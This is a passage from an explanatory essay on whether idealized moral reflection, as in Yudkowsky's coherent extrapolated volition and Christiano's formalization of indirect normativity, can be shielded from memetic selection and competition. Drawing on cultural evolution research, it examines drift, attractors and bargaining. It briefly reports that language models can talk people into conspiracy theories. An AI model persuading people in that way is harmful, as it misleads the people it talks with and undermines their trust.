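# Whether idealized reflection can be insulated from competition and memetic selection

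## What idealized reflection is, and how selection could reach it

Idealized reflection is thinking about what to value, done under better conditions than people have now, with more knowledge, more time and less pressure. People might carry it out, or someone might only predict where it would lead. It matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, because under several proposals a powerful AI would have to find out what people would value after such reflection and act on the answer, rather than follow a list of values it was given.

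Suppose a group of people do the reflecting themselves. They are safe and well fed, none of them can gain money or power from the outcome, and they talk carefully for a thousand years. They begin with dozens of incompatible views about what matters and end with one, which all of them sincerely hold. That view may have won because it was the best available, or because it was easy to remember and awkward to argue against in public, or because its adherents never tired of talking. The participants cannot easily tell which happened, since people who have been persuaded of an idea usually think they had good reason to accept it. Can any arrangement prevent ideas from winning for reasons unrelated to their merit?

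### Why define a target by reflection

The wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* distinguishes what people choose from what they want. In its example, a diamond is in one of two boxes, and Fred, who does not know which, picks box A. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B would not help Fred by handing him box A. The entry calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Extrapolated volition applies this distinction to values. It is what a person or group would want after idealized reflection, rather than what they ask for now. The best-known proposal of this kind is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI predicts what humanity as a whole would want and acts where the predicted wishes agree.

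One argument against simply listing values is that past lists would have aged badly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligent machine to maximize glorious deaths in battle. There is little reason to think the present generation is the first to get everything right. Lists also leave things out. The philosopher William Frankena listed more than 25 things worth having for their own sake, from consciousness to contentment, and the article treats even that list as incomplete.

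Letting values change freely doesn't solve the problem either, because a change need not be an improvement. Having the AI forecast what civilization will think in a thousand years and adopt that wouldn't help. The AI's presence would alter the forecast, and without the AI, people might by then have tampered with their brains and ended up in a permanent, pointless bliss. These problems make an indirect specification appealing, since it names a process for arriving at values and some test of which changes count as progress. Arbital suggests counting changes that come from learning facts, weighing more arguments and understanding oneself better.

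An indirect specification is also politically attractive, because people with opposed values might agree on a process before any of them knows its result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle it by experiment. But the process has to include weighing arguments, and arguments change minds for reasons other than their quality.

### When ideas undergo selection

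Memetic selection is the process by which some ideas become common because they are better at being adopted, kept and passed on. The notion comes from evolutionary biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. These principles apply whether the resemblance is passed on through genes or culture. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) restates them as variation, retention and differential fitness, and applies them to ideas as well as AI systems. Retention does not require exact copying, so an argument is retained if someone retells its gist in their own words.

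An ordinary discussion meets all three conditions. Participants offer different arguments, listeners pick up and repeat some of them, and some are repeated more than others. None of this requires war or poverty. Selection doesn't even require scarcity, as Lewontin showed with two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If the strains start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, the faster one makes up four fifths of the total after two hours, though neither has taken anything from the other.

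Attention and assent are scarce in a discussion however rich the participants are, because listening takes time and nobody can wholeheartedly accept two contradictory views. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* models public topics as competing for attention, using equations that ecologists use for species that share a resource. In the data behind the model, topics rose and fell ever faster, but this trend was much weaker in systems for communicating knowledge. This suggests that the setting in which people exchange ideas matters. However, the finding is only about the pace of turnover, and topics can still compete for attention when turnover is slow.

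In a laboratory game, selection occurred among people who were not competing for anything. *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* (Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues, 2014) analysed four groups of eight people who had to convey 16 concepts, such as "soap opera", to a partner by drawing, without using language. Partners changed over seven rounds until everyone in a group had played with everyone else. The average number of distinct signs for a concept within a group fell from 4.19 in the first round to 1.64 in the last. Tracking each concept in each group gave 64 histories of signs spreading or dying out. Random copying could explain 28% of them. The other 72% required some bias in what people adopted, and the best-fitting explanation was that players kept their own sign until they met a better one.

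Newcomers recognized the winning signs faster and more accurately than the early ones, yet the four groups settled on different signs for the same concepts. Selection can therefore favor better options and still produce an agreement that another group, starting with the same task, would not have reached. The game also had a clear standard of success, which was whether a sign was understood, and a discussion about ultimate values may lack such a standard.

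### Drift, hitchhiking and attractors

An idea can become common without any selection in its favour. Drift is change in values that is not driven by selection pressure or good reasons. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* traces a standard model of drift to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, who treated each new generation as learning from randomly drawn cultural parents. In a small group, this random sampling can permanently remove a view.

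The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that a trait evolves by selection only if differences in that trait helped cause the differences in success. This excludes accidents and hitchhiking, where a trait spreads because it happens to accompany another trait that causes the success. For example, a doctrine about animals might spread through a discussion only because the same admired speaker also held a popular doctrine about death.

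Popularity is therefore a poor guide to an idea's own qualities. *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (2012) simulates a social network whose users see only part of what others send them. A few messages go viral and most vanish, much as on Twitter, although the model assumes no difference in intrinsic value between them. Limited attention and the shape of the network are enough to produce this pattern. By Godfrey-Smith's test, the content of the winning messages was not selected.

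Attractors, which are states that a process tends to move towards from many starting points, complicate the picture further. People who pass on an idea often rebuild it in a form that comes naturally to them. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that such convergent transformation can produce and maintain culture by itself. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* gives the example of beliefs about the moon. People may see it as a being with intentions or as a big rock, and mixtures of the two views tend to shift towards one or the other because the unmixed views are more coherent. In a model by Henrich and Boyd that combined this tendency with selection, selection alone decided which view prevailed. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, grant that selection models have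 brought substantial progress, but object that they idealize away the constructive side of transmission, which may be critical. The objection has some force for a long reflection, because a thousand years of discussion could end in the view that human minds find easiest to reconstruct, even if that view never beat a rival in argument.

### Convincingness and merit

An argument's convincingness is how likely the people who hear it are to accept it. Its merit is how much it deserves to be accepted, by some stated standard. If listeners judge well, selection for convincing arguments is also selection for arguments with merit.

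The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that Godfrey-Smith discusses, makes the relation exact:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Let Z be the merit of the view a person holds, and w how far that view spreads in the next round of discussion, relative to the average. The left side of the equation is the change in average merit across the group. The covariance is positive if better views spread more and negative if worse ones do. The last term is the average change in merit as people pass views on, weighted by how far each view spreads. It is negative if, for example, arguments lose their qualifications in the retelling.

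Suppose five people hold a view with merit 8 and five hold a catchier one with merit 4, so the average merit is 6. After a round of discussion in which everyone may have spoken sincerely, one person switches to the catchier view. The two views' relative successes are then 0.8 and 1.2, the covariance between relative success and merit is −0.4, and average merit has dropped to 5.6.

An idea can spread without being true or good for the people who hold it. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which spread with great force and ruined many of its followers. AI systems can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but according to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), they can also talk people into them.

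In these cases the belief can be checked against facts. Values are harder to check, and hardest on the view that what is valuable for a person simply is whatever that person would value after ideal reflection, because that view leaves no independent answer for the reflection to get wrong. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would have this effect. The book might be a kind of brainwashing, or it might reveal a more compelling way to live, and readers will take the second view once they have finished it. Their endorsement is weak evidence against brainwashing, since a sufficiently thorough brainwashing would produce it too.

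One possible test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If it would, people's acceptance of the conclusion does not depend on its content. Carlsmith finds the test helpful but incomplete. People become attached to their home towns through a process that would have worked for any other town, and few regard that as manipulation. Some ideas might also take over a mind precisely because of their content. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever defer to the selves they would become, and must partly decide what to be. Those who still want to defer need a standard of merit that does not come from the reflection's final verdict, such as the truth of its factual premises or the standards that the participants held when they began.

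### Where selection can enter

Insulation is any arrangement meant to stop competition or memetic selection from affecting the outcome of reflection. Competition here means rivalry for resources, power or influence in which the winners' values spread because they won. Selection can affect reflection in four ways, and an arrangement that blocks one may not block the others.

Some selection happens before reflection starts, because people arrive with values and habits of argument that earlier contests have shaped. The Greeks' admiration for death in battle plausibly owed something to centuries of war, and Greek warriors reflecting in a sealed room would have brought it in with them. The choice of participants matters too, because it determines which inherited values are present and in what proportion.

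Pressure can also come from outside during the reflection. If rivals are gaining wealth or weapons, participants have a reason to hurry and to prefer conclusions that help them keep up. Outsiders may pay to influence them. One proposed remedy, decoupling, is to have AI systems compete on people's behalf so that the people can deliberate undisturbed.

Inside the reflection, selection can work on arguments or on participants. In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model, as *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes it, a cultural trait can spread through biased transmission when people interact or through differences in how its carriers reproduce and die. A slogan that survives retelling spreads in the first way. A view can become more common in something like the second way if its holders stay in a long discussion while others leave or fall silent. A view may also benefit from having more visible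 or vocal holders, which *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* counts as a source of selection.

The remaining way selection could reach idealized reflection is through the choice of procedure and of when to stop. Someone has to decide who speaks, in what order people read the books and how votes count, and each decision favours some views over others. This is true even of well-meant rules. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) warns that AI moderation designed to reduce harmful conflict may also remove productive disagreement and tilt a culture towards conformity. Ending the discussion at the first consensus favours views that are good at producing consensus, while a fixed closing date favours whichever view is ahead that day. Using a further round of reflection to choose the procedure doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to decide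 how to run that round.

### Three opening positions

Supporters of insulation hold that sealing reflection off from competition removes the main source of distortion. Outside, people have to believe and say what helps them win customers, elections and wars, and doubts that slow them down put them at a disadvantage. Without those rewards, participants have far less reason to mislead one another or themselves. They will still make mistakes, but nothing will consistently bias those mistakes in one direction, and with enough time they can find and correct them.

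Sceptics reply that sealing off the reflection only moves the competition inside, where attention and assent are still scarce and small advantages compound over long periods. If one participant in a thousand holds a view, and the ratio of its supporters to everyone else grows by 1% a year, about 95% of the group will hold it after a thousand years. The advantage need have nothing to do with merit, so the extra time meant to allow correction can instead let a slight bias spread through the group.

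Others think that some selection keeps thinking sound, so perfect insulation would be a mistake even if it were possible. A commenter in the thread *decoupling deliberation from competition* distinguishes a rosy version of this view, in which a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, from a pessimistic one, in which nearly everyone goes wrong and there would be no progress without competition. Markov and Markov's simulations in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* lend the view some support. Competition between groups effectively cleared parasitic ideas out of the simulated cultures, while selection among individuals hardly affected which ideas survived. But the groups that lasted were those with the more efficient cultures, and a culture can efficiently serve almost any values.

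## Coherent extrapolated volition: predicting what humanity would want

Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, an AI would predict where the thousand years of discussion would lead and act on the result, so people would not have to hold the discussion or keep the peace during it. Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, as an answer to what to do with a superintelligence once its builders know how to give it a goal. The proposal's central component is a "dynamic", a procedure that starts from a detailed model of people's minds, adds whatever else the AI knows, and estimates what those people would want.

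### The four idealizing clauses

Compared with people today, the people in the prediction know more, think faster, are more the people they wished they were, and have grown up farther together.

"Knew more" covers mistakes of fact, such as Fred's choice of the wrong box. "Thought faster" covers solutions that people would reach with more time or more brainpower. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

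The clause about wished-for selves deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real reason is hatred of Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a desire that will grow stronger over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

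Under the last clause, people develop in contact with others. Someone who made every decision "alone in a padded cell" would become a different person from someone who argues, learns and makes friends, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes predicting the second person.

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how much to trust such predictions. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain about not getting the banana but would not want it after getting it. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. At short distance, the person would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at long distance the wish would make no sense to them.

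### Combining wishes

The AI should act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, show little muddle or spread, and meet no strong opposition. Yudkowsky calls this coherence. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In the Arbital article's example, nearly everyone might object to an AI turning them into paperclips, while their views on pizza toppings stay far apart. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

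Taking action requires more agreement than preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

He also has a reason to expect some coherence. India's hatred of Pakistan and Pakistan's hatred of India point in opposite directions and cancel out, whereas Gandhi's love for everyone and Martin Luther King's add up. Combining wishes is therefore itself a filter, because a wish gains weight if other people's wishes are compatible with it. In this example the compatible wishes are plausibly also the better ones, but the filter would equally favor a wish that many people share only because it spread well.

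### A starting point that can replace itself

Yudkowsky does not expect the programmers to get the dynamic right. He calls it an initial dynamic because the AI would use it to find out what people would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution, or something nobody has thought of yet.

This is why *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* starts from everyone's combined volition instead of granting each individual their own extrapolated wish. A collective procedure can give individuals power later, but separate individual procedures could not change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. While still writing, Yudkowsky came to doubt the rules about coherence for a similar reason, because people who must compromise to change a rule may never be able to get rid of compromise itself. He concluded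 that a sufficiently strong win for one view might have to be enough to rewrite the whole procedure. That makes the programmers' errors easier to correct, but it also means that whichever view dominates at the moment of rewriting can set the terms for everything afterwards. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that a selfish 80% of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20%.

As a safeguard, the AI must not guess if people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down. Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The answer is limited this way because a more detailed veto would let present prejudices back in. He suggests that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial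 marriages of 2000 and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea.

The Arbital article describes this as a choice between two dangers. If the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and looked at its output, they might have overridden it because they were appalled by the lack of glorious deaths. If they had refused to look, a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out. The article also proposes that the AI extrapolate the project's contributors separately and let their combined volition approve or reject everyone's. After a rejection, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without any decision processes that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. A second rejection would end the attempt.

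Such checks can themselves create selection. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries at defining CEV, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). The Arbital article warns that if they made a dozen tries, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Repeated testing would favour procedures that look good to the tester, much as discussion can favour arguments that sound good to the listener.

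### Why a prediction might escape competition

Predicting what humanity would want seems to be a good way to avoid the pressures that distort real debates. The modelled people do not depend on companies for a living or have to defend a border, and no rival state gains on them while they deliberate, provided that the AI finishes before someone else builds a dangerous one.

The proposal is also meant to reduce the motive for fighting over the AI. In a thought experiment in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, al-Qaeda programmers worry that they might build their mistakes into a superintelligence. They ask what they would advise an atheistic American Jew in the same position to do. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would ignore it. The best they can tell him is to distrust his present opinions, to extrapolate what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole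 world in case his errors run too deep. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give them. Each side can accept this approach because each expects better-informed people to agree with its views.

An accurate election forecast includes the effects of the campaign. Similarly, if the AI models people who campaign, its prediction will include the effects of their campaigning, even though no living person has given a speech. The absence of rivalry among real people therefore protects the result from competition less than it appears to, and the conduct of the modelled people matters more.

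Extrapolated people may have motives to compete. Because they know more, they might realize that an AI will act on their conclusions, and they could then argue strategically instead of sincerely. The Arbital article covers one such case. If an extrapolated person worries about the contributors' check, the AI deletes the worry and continues as though the person had never had it. Making sure that no other kind of strategic thought remains is harder than deleting this known one.

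Rivalry can also enter through the arithmetic that combines people's wishes. One candidate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different positions negotiate. In its original form, each delegate has a random chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing why this is dangerous. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the other 99% all want the same heaven, worth 1 to each of them. Failed talks are then worth

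0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each member of the majority. They would do better with an empty universe, worth 0, so the 1% can demand practically the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out starting from a random dictator. Other rules may avoid the problem, but the example shows that people's bargaining positions can decide the outcome of a computation in which nobody has fought or earned anything.

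### Letting social influence in

The proposal allows some memetic selection. Yudkowsky includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" partly so the extrapolation can capture "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness". He believes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he recalls how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. Changes like the end of segregation depended on people protesting, arguing and shaming one another, so extrapolating individuals in isolation might miss what caused those changes.

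*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that CEV "may judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating", and gives the example of the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Such a show might attract the most viewers in open competition, but the AI could leave that competition out of its model.

Someone still has to decide which influences to leave out, and that choice can affect the judgement needed to make it. For example, if the modelled people grow up with ridicule, they may see it as a healthy check on pompous ideas and want to keep it, but if they grow up without it, they may see it as cruelty that silences shy people and want to keep it out. The AI needs their judgement to decide whether to include ridicule, but it has to include or exclude ridicule before it can obtain that judgement. Consulting people as they are today does not help much, because they have lived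 with ridicule all their lives.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar circle with wisdom. People cannot define wisdom by asking how they would define it if they were wiser, because the question already uses the word. But the AI can start from their present ideas and predict what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. It then predicts what those wiser people would mean, and repeats this until the answer stops changing, while tracking the growing distance from the starting point. Treating ridicule the same way would remove the logical circle, because each round relies only on the previous round's answer.

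But the starting point may decide which stable answer the process reaches. Suppose that in every round each modelled person asks three others, chosen at random, whether ridicule is a legitimate influence, and adopts the majority's view. If a share x of people approve at the start of a round, the share who approve at the end is the chance that at least two of the three do:

x′ = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³

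If 45% approve at first, approval falls to 42.5% after one round, 26% after four and less than 2% after seven. Starting from 55%, it rises above 98% after seven rounds. Either way, almost everyone ends up sincerely convinced, and further rounds change almost nothing. These opposite outcomes result from a ten-point difference in initial approval, which might reflect only what was on television when the AI measured it.

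Real people also respond to reasons, which could pull both groups towards the same answer. Yet Yudkowsky allows that different acceptable starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, which he calls "self-consistent attractors". The AI could survey these and predict which one humane philosophers would think best, but it would need some procedure for extrapolating the philosophers. If several end points remain, each best by its own criterion, he is content as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. He accepts that the programmers' choices could have a huge effect on humanity's future, but so could something as trivial as a bird chirping outside their window.

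Carlsmith is more wary of judging a procedure by whether people who have gone through it approve of it. Thorough brainwashing could pass that test, and so could a very wide range of other procedures. Iteration therefore solves the circularity problem, but the programmers must still choose which influences to begin with.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also permits a small search among procedures. If people's wishes do not cohere, the AI may extrapolate further, or try a second order of evaluation, before it gives up. Procedures with strong pressure to conform will tend to produce more agreement, so a search for coherence could favour conformity. Yudkowsky limits this risk by letting the AI vary only these two things, having it stop at a satisfactory answer instead of searching for the most coherent one, and asking a Last Judge to check that the answer makes sense.

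### Values that past selection has already shaped

Even perfectly chosen influences would act on people whom earlier selection has already shaped. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that biological and cultural evolution favoured short-term survival and tribal cohesion, which differ from the flourishing of large technological societies. One of their examples is corruption. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten respondents said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational responses to institutions that enrich the powerful, but add that the attitudes also help sustain those institutions.

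CEV could undo part of this. Someone who tolerates bribery because nothing gets done without it does not value bribery for its own sake, and would probably stop defending it after seeing how a better-run society works. Loyalty to kin over strangers would be harder to undo. It may have begun as a response to the same conditions, but many people now value it for its own sake, and learning where it came from would not show that it is mistaken.

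Asking who people wish they were does not clearly help either, because past influences shaped those wishes too. Fred acquired his belief that hatred never justifies killing, just as he acquired his hatred of Steve. When the AI weakens the hatred and keeps the belief, it favors one acquired attitude over another. Carlsmith raises the same problem for desires in general, asking why a desire about one's desires should overrule the desire it is about.

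A doctrine's past success in winning followers also affects its initial weight in the extrapolation. Suppose two doctrines have equal merit by any standard, but one tells its adherents to seek converts and has a billion adherents, while the other does not and has a million. The extrapolation then begins with a thousand times as many people inclined toward the missionary doctrine. Weighting everyone equally is fair to the people, but it carries the effects of past competition between doctrines into the new process. Better information might lead people to abandon both doctrines, but if any attachment to them survives, the missionary one keeps its advantage in numbers.

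Yudkowsky's hopes depend partly on the quality of the values people have inherited from past selection. He believes humanity's moral ideas have mostly improved, in which case those values are worth extrapolating. But if selection mainly rewarded conquest and conversion, the idealization described in the four clauses would have to correct a great deal, using the judgement of people shaped by that same selection.

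Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because correctness still depends on what people would want. They would add minimum standards that do not depend on anyone's wishes, namely factual accuracy, competence, honesty and the predictable application of law. Applying these standards could expose an extrapolation that relied on false beliefs. But Kazeev and Phan accept that some conflicts, such as growth against conservation or individualism against collectivism, have no external benchmark. These are among the questions on which people might most want a long reflection.

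### Is there a shared volition to find?

A more radical objection is that humanity may have no common volition beneath its cultural differences. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) hold that societies contain deep disagreements which no argument would remove, and that people live together through conventions and ways of settling conflict. They reject the view, which they associate with Yudkowsky among others, that society has some deep and perhaps hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If much of what people want rests on precedent, an extrapolation that removed the accidents of culture might have little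 left to extrapolate from.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) oppose what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They also argue that standards of evidence and justification vary with culture like any other norm. People often follow inherited practices without knowing why they work, and cannot easily tell important rules from silly ones. Such variation in standards would also affect the clause about thinking faster, because the AI needs some standard of good reasoning before it can predict what faster thinkers would conclude.

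The evidence for permanent disagreement is limited. Leibo and colleagues allow that better information and deliberation could resolve some disagreements. They point to disputes that persist among people with more education, information and time to think, but even the best-placed of these people have had only decades to reflect, with ordinary human brains. CEV also assumes less than the axiom does. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at a grand unifying moral theory, and he accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. The objection is most serious if people expect CEV to decide what the whole future should be like, and much less serious if they expect it only to prevent a catastrophe that nearly every culture would want to avoid.

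### What "corrupted" could mean

If the target is defined as whatever the process yields, the process can't yield the wrong target, but the AI might still compute the process badly. Yudkowsky worries, for instance, that a ban on simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious could bias the predictions. A model of human conversation might also have attractors of its own, as conversations between AI models do. These would be errors in computing the process. But if the AI computed it faithfully and the catchiest doctrine won out, that doctrine would be the target by definition, so it would make no sense to call the result corrupted.

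The Arbital article comes close to this position, since it identifies what is right, for a given speaker, with that speaker's extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper leaves more room for error. He writes that a CEV has no moral authority, that people need not change their opinions to match it, and that a Last Judge might have to stop it. These claims presuppose that something outside the process can count against its result.

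Carlsmith shows how hard it is to say what that something would be. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something he can only describe as a bit like happiness, although it is probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith cannot, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as a human.

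Freedom from scarcity does not settle whether reflection can be insulated from memetic selection. Carlsmith also imagines a ghost of himself that needs nothing, has unlimited time, and can copy itself and invite anyone who has ever lived. The ghosts build a civilization, and crowds of them watch over any ghost who tries a risky line of thought. Their reflection seems as protected from competition for resources as any could be, yet Carlsmith still wonders whether they would manage to contain dangerous ideas. He is inclined to defer to them early on but loses confidence as they become harder to understand.

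Suppose an extrapolation ends with humanity agreeing that people should remove their capacity for grief. Whether this result is corrupt depends on the standard.

One possible standard is **an independent moral truth**. If there are facts about the value of grief, the extrapolated people have either found them or missed them. By this standard, they could be wrong even if everyone shared the error and no further reflection would correct it. The weakness is that applying the standard requires a way to learn these facts, and anyone who had a reliable one could give it to the AI and skip the extrapolation. On the view that Carlsmith examines, the facts do not exist.

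**Present endorsement of the process.** People today could review how the agreement came about and object to particular steps. They might accept that the modelled people had long talks with others who had already given up grief, but object if the defenders of grief fell silent because everyone laughed at them. Reviewers can catch methods of influence they already recognize as unfair, but they miss biases they share. Greek reviewers, for example, might have seen nothing wrong with giving extra weight to brave men's opinions. Reviewers can also miss the combined effect of many small steps that each look acceptable. Carlsmith adds that people's ideas about good procedure conflict with one another and might vary with the weather or what they had for breakfast. If those ideas are treated as final, nobody can find out that their ideas about procedure were mistaken.

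To test how much an outcome depends on chance, the AI could repeat the extrapolation while varying who meets whom, the order in which they hear arguments, and other accidents. If half the runs keep grief and half remove it, the outcome depends heavily on chance. If drift alone picked one of ten equally likely views in each run, the probability that ten independent runs would all agree is 10 × (1/10)¹⁰, or one in a billion. Agreement would therefore practically rule out that kind of drift, but not an error common to every run, such as a bias that people inherited or a flaw in the AI's model of them. Carlsmith considers an extreme case in which an idea takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. Every run would agree, but this would not be evidence that the idea deserved to win.

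The AI can learn more from repeating the extrapolation if it also changes which influences it includes. It could run the extrapolation with and without ridicule, with speeches or with written arguments only, or with each doctrine starting from the same number of adherents. A conclusion that stayed the same in all these runs would not depend on any one of the influences that were changed, which is probably the best evidence of insulation that CEV could offer. If a conclusion did change, the result would need interpreting. For example, if slaveholders gave up slavery only in the runs where they heard former slaves describe their lives, few people would call their conclusion corrupt because it depended on that influence. To treat testimony differently from ridicule, someone has to judge which influences are legitimate, and people can only make that judgement with the standards they have now.

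The choice would hardly affect some conclusions. Carlsmith thinks that almost none of his plausible idealized selves would torture cats or devote their resources to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about everything else. This supports Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. Most versions of the procedure would probably rule out human extinction, but a detailed plan for the next billion years is much more likely to depend on which influences the programmers let in.

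## One person thinking alone in a sealed simulation

Coherent extrapolated volition requires programmers to choose which social influences the AI should model. *A formalization of indirect normativity*, by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), avoids most of that choice by leaving society out. It defines the AI's goal as what one simulated person would output after thinking for a very long time with an extremely powerful computer. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values indirectly. Christiano did not consider his version an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

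### How the proposal works

The definition starts with a mathematical description of the brain of one person, here called Anna. Researchers could scan her brain and define Anna as whatever model a brute-force search would find to explain the scans. They would then describe a virtual environment in which she has unlimited computing power and as much time as she needs.

Anna outputs a single number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. Even one number could express her values, because she could use her computer to simulate the AI and its world, and output a high number only if she approves of what the AI does.

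The AI needs only reasonable beliefs about the simulation's result, so nobody has to run it, much as a mathematician can know that a product will be even without multiplying it out. People can already guess that Anna would give a low number to a world full of torture, and a capable AI should be able to guess this too. A commenter in *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, doubts that an AI could guess this just because people can. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the scans, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the data, people would still expect torture to score badly, but an AI could not deduce this from the definition alone. Another participant hopes that the AI would realize it can learn about the definition by watching people or asking them.

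### What the sealing removes

Anna has no rivals who could become richer or better armed while she thinks, so she has no reason to hurry or to prefer conclusions that would help her win. She has no voters or employers to please. A view can't gain influence by having more or louder adherents, and no dissenter can get tired and leave. The AI can't lobby her either, if the designers follow a suggestion from the discussion and block all outside input to the simulation.

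Sealing the simulation doesn't undo the selection that shaped Anna before she entered, and whoever chose her over another candidate may have decided much of the outcome. Her peculiarities have full weight here, whereas one person's would count for very little among the billions of people in Yudkowsky's proposal.

Anna may not stay alone for long. A commenter objected that someone locked in a box for life to settle a moral question might become mentally ill, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied in *formalizing value extrapolation* that such a person would probably build an extremely pleasant environment early on, and create a community to work with. Its members could be copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Company might keep her sane, but it would also expose her again to persuasion, concern for reputation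 and pressure to agree with the majority. Another participant thinks the task is far too hard for one person, because Anna would have to organize a productive society and keep both its values and her own from drifting.

Thinking alone also has risks. Anna's first decisions about her surroundings could influence all her later ones, so a small difference at the start might lead to a very different answer. She could create an attractive companion, move on to stronger pleasures and put off the question forever. Christiano adds that she would soon realize she is in a hypothetical situation, which might change how much she thinks people in such situations matter. That change could be a moral insight, or just an effect of being in one herself.

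In the best case for insulation, Anna avoids these problems and works alone, sane and diligent, for as long as she needs. She will still come up with many arguments, remember some, and develop the ones that convince her. The arguments therefore vary, persist, and lead to new arguments at different rates, as Lewontin's principles require, even though this all happens in one head.

### A model of the search

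In this section, an argument has merit to the extent that it deserves acceptance by the standards Anna held when she entered the simulation, applied without mistakes. If we instead defined merit by where her thinking ends up, she could veer towards maximizing bricks, as in Carlsmith's example, and make that the right goal by sticking with it.

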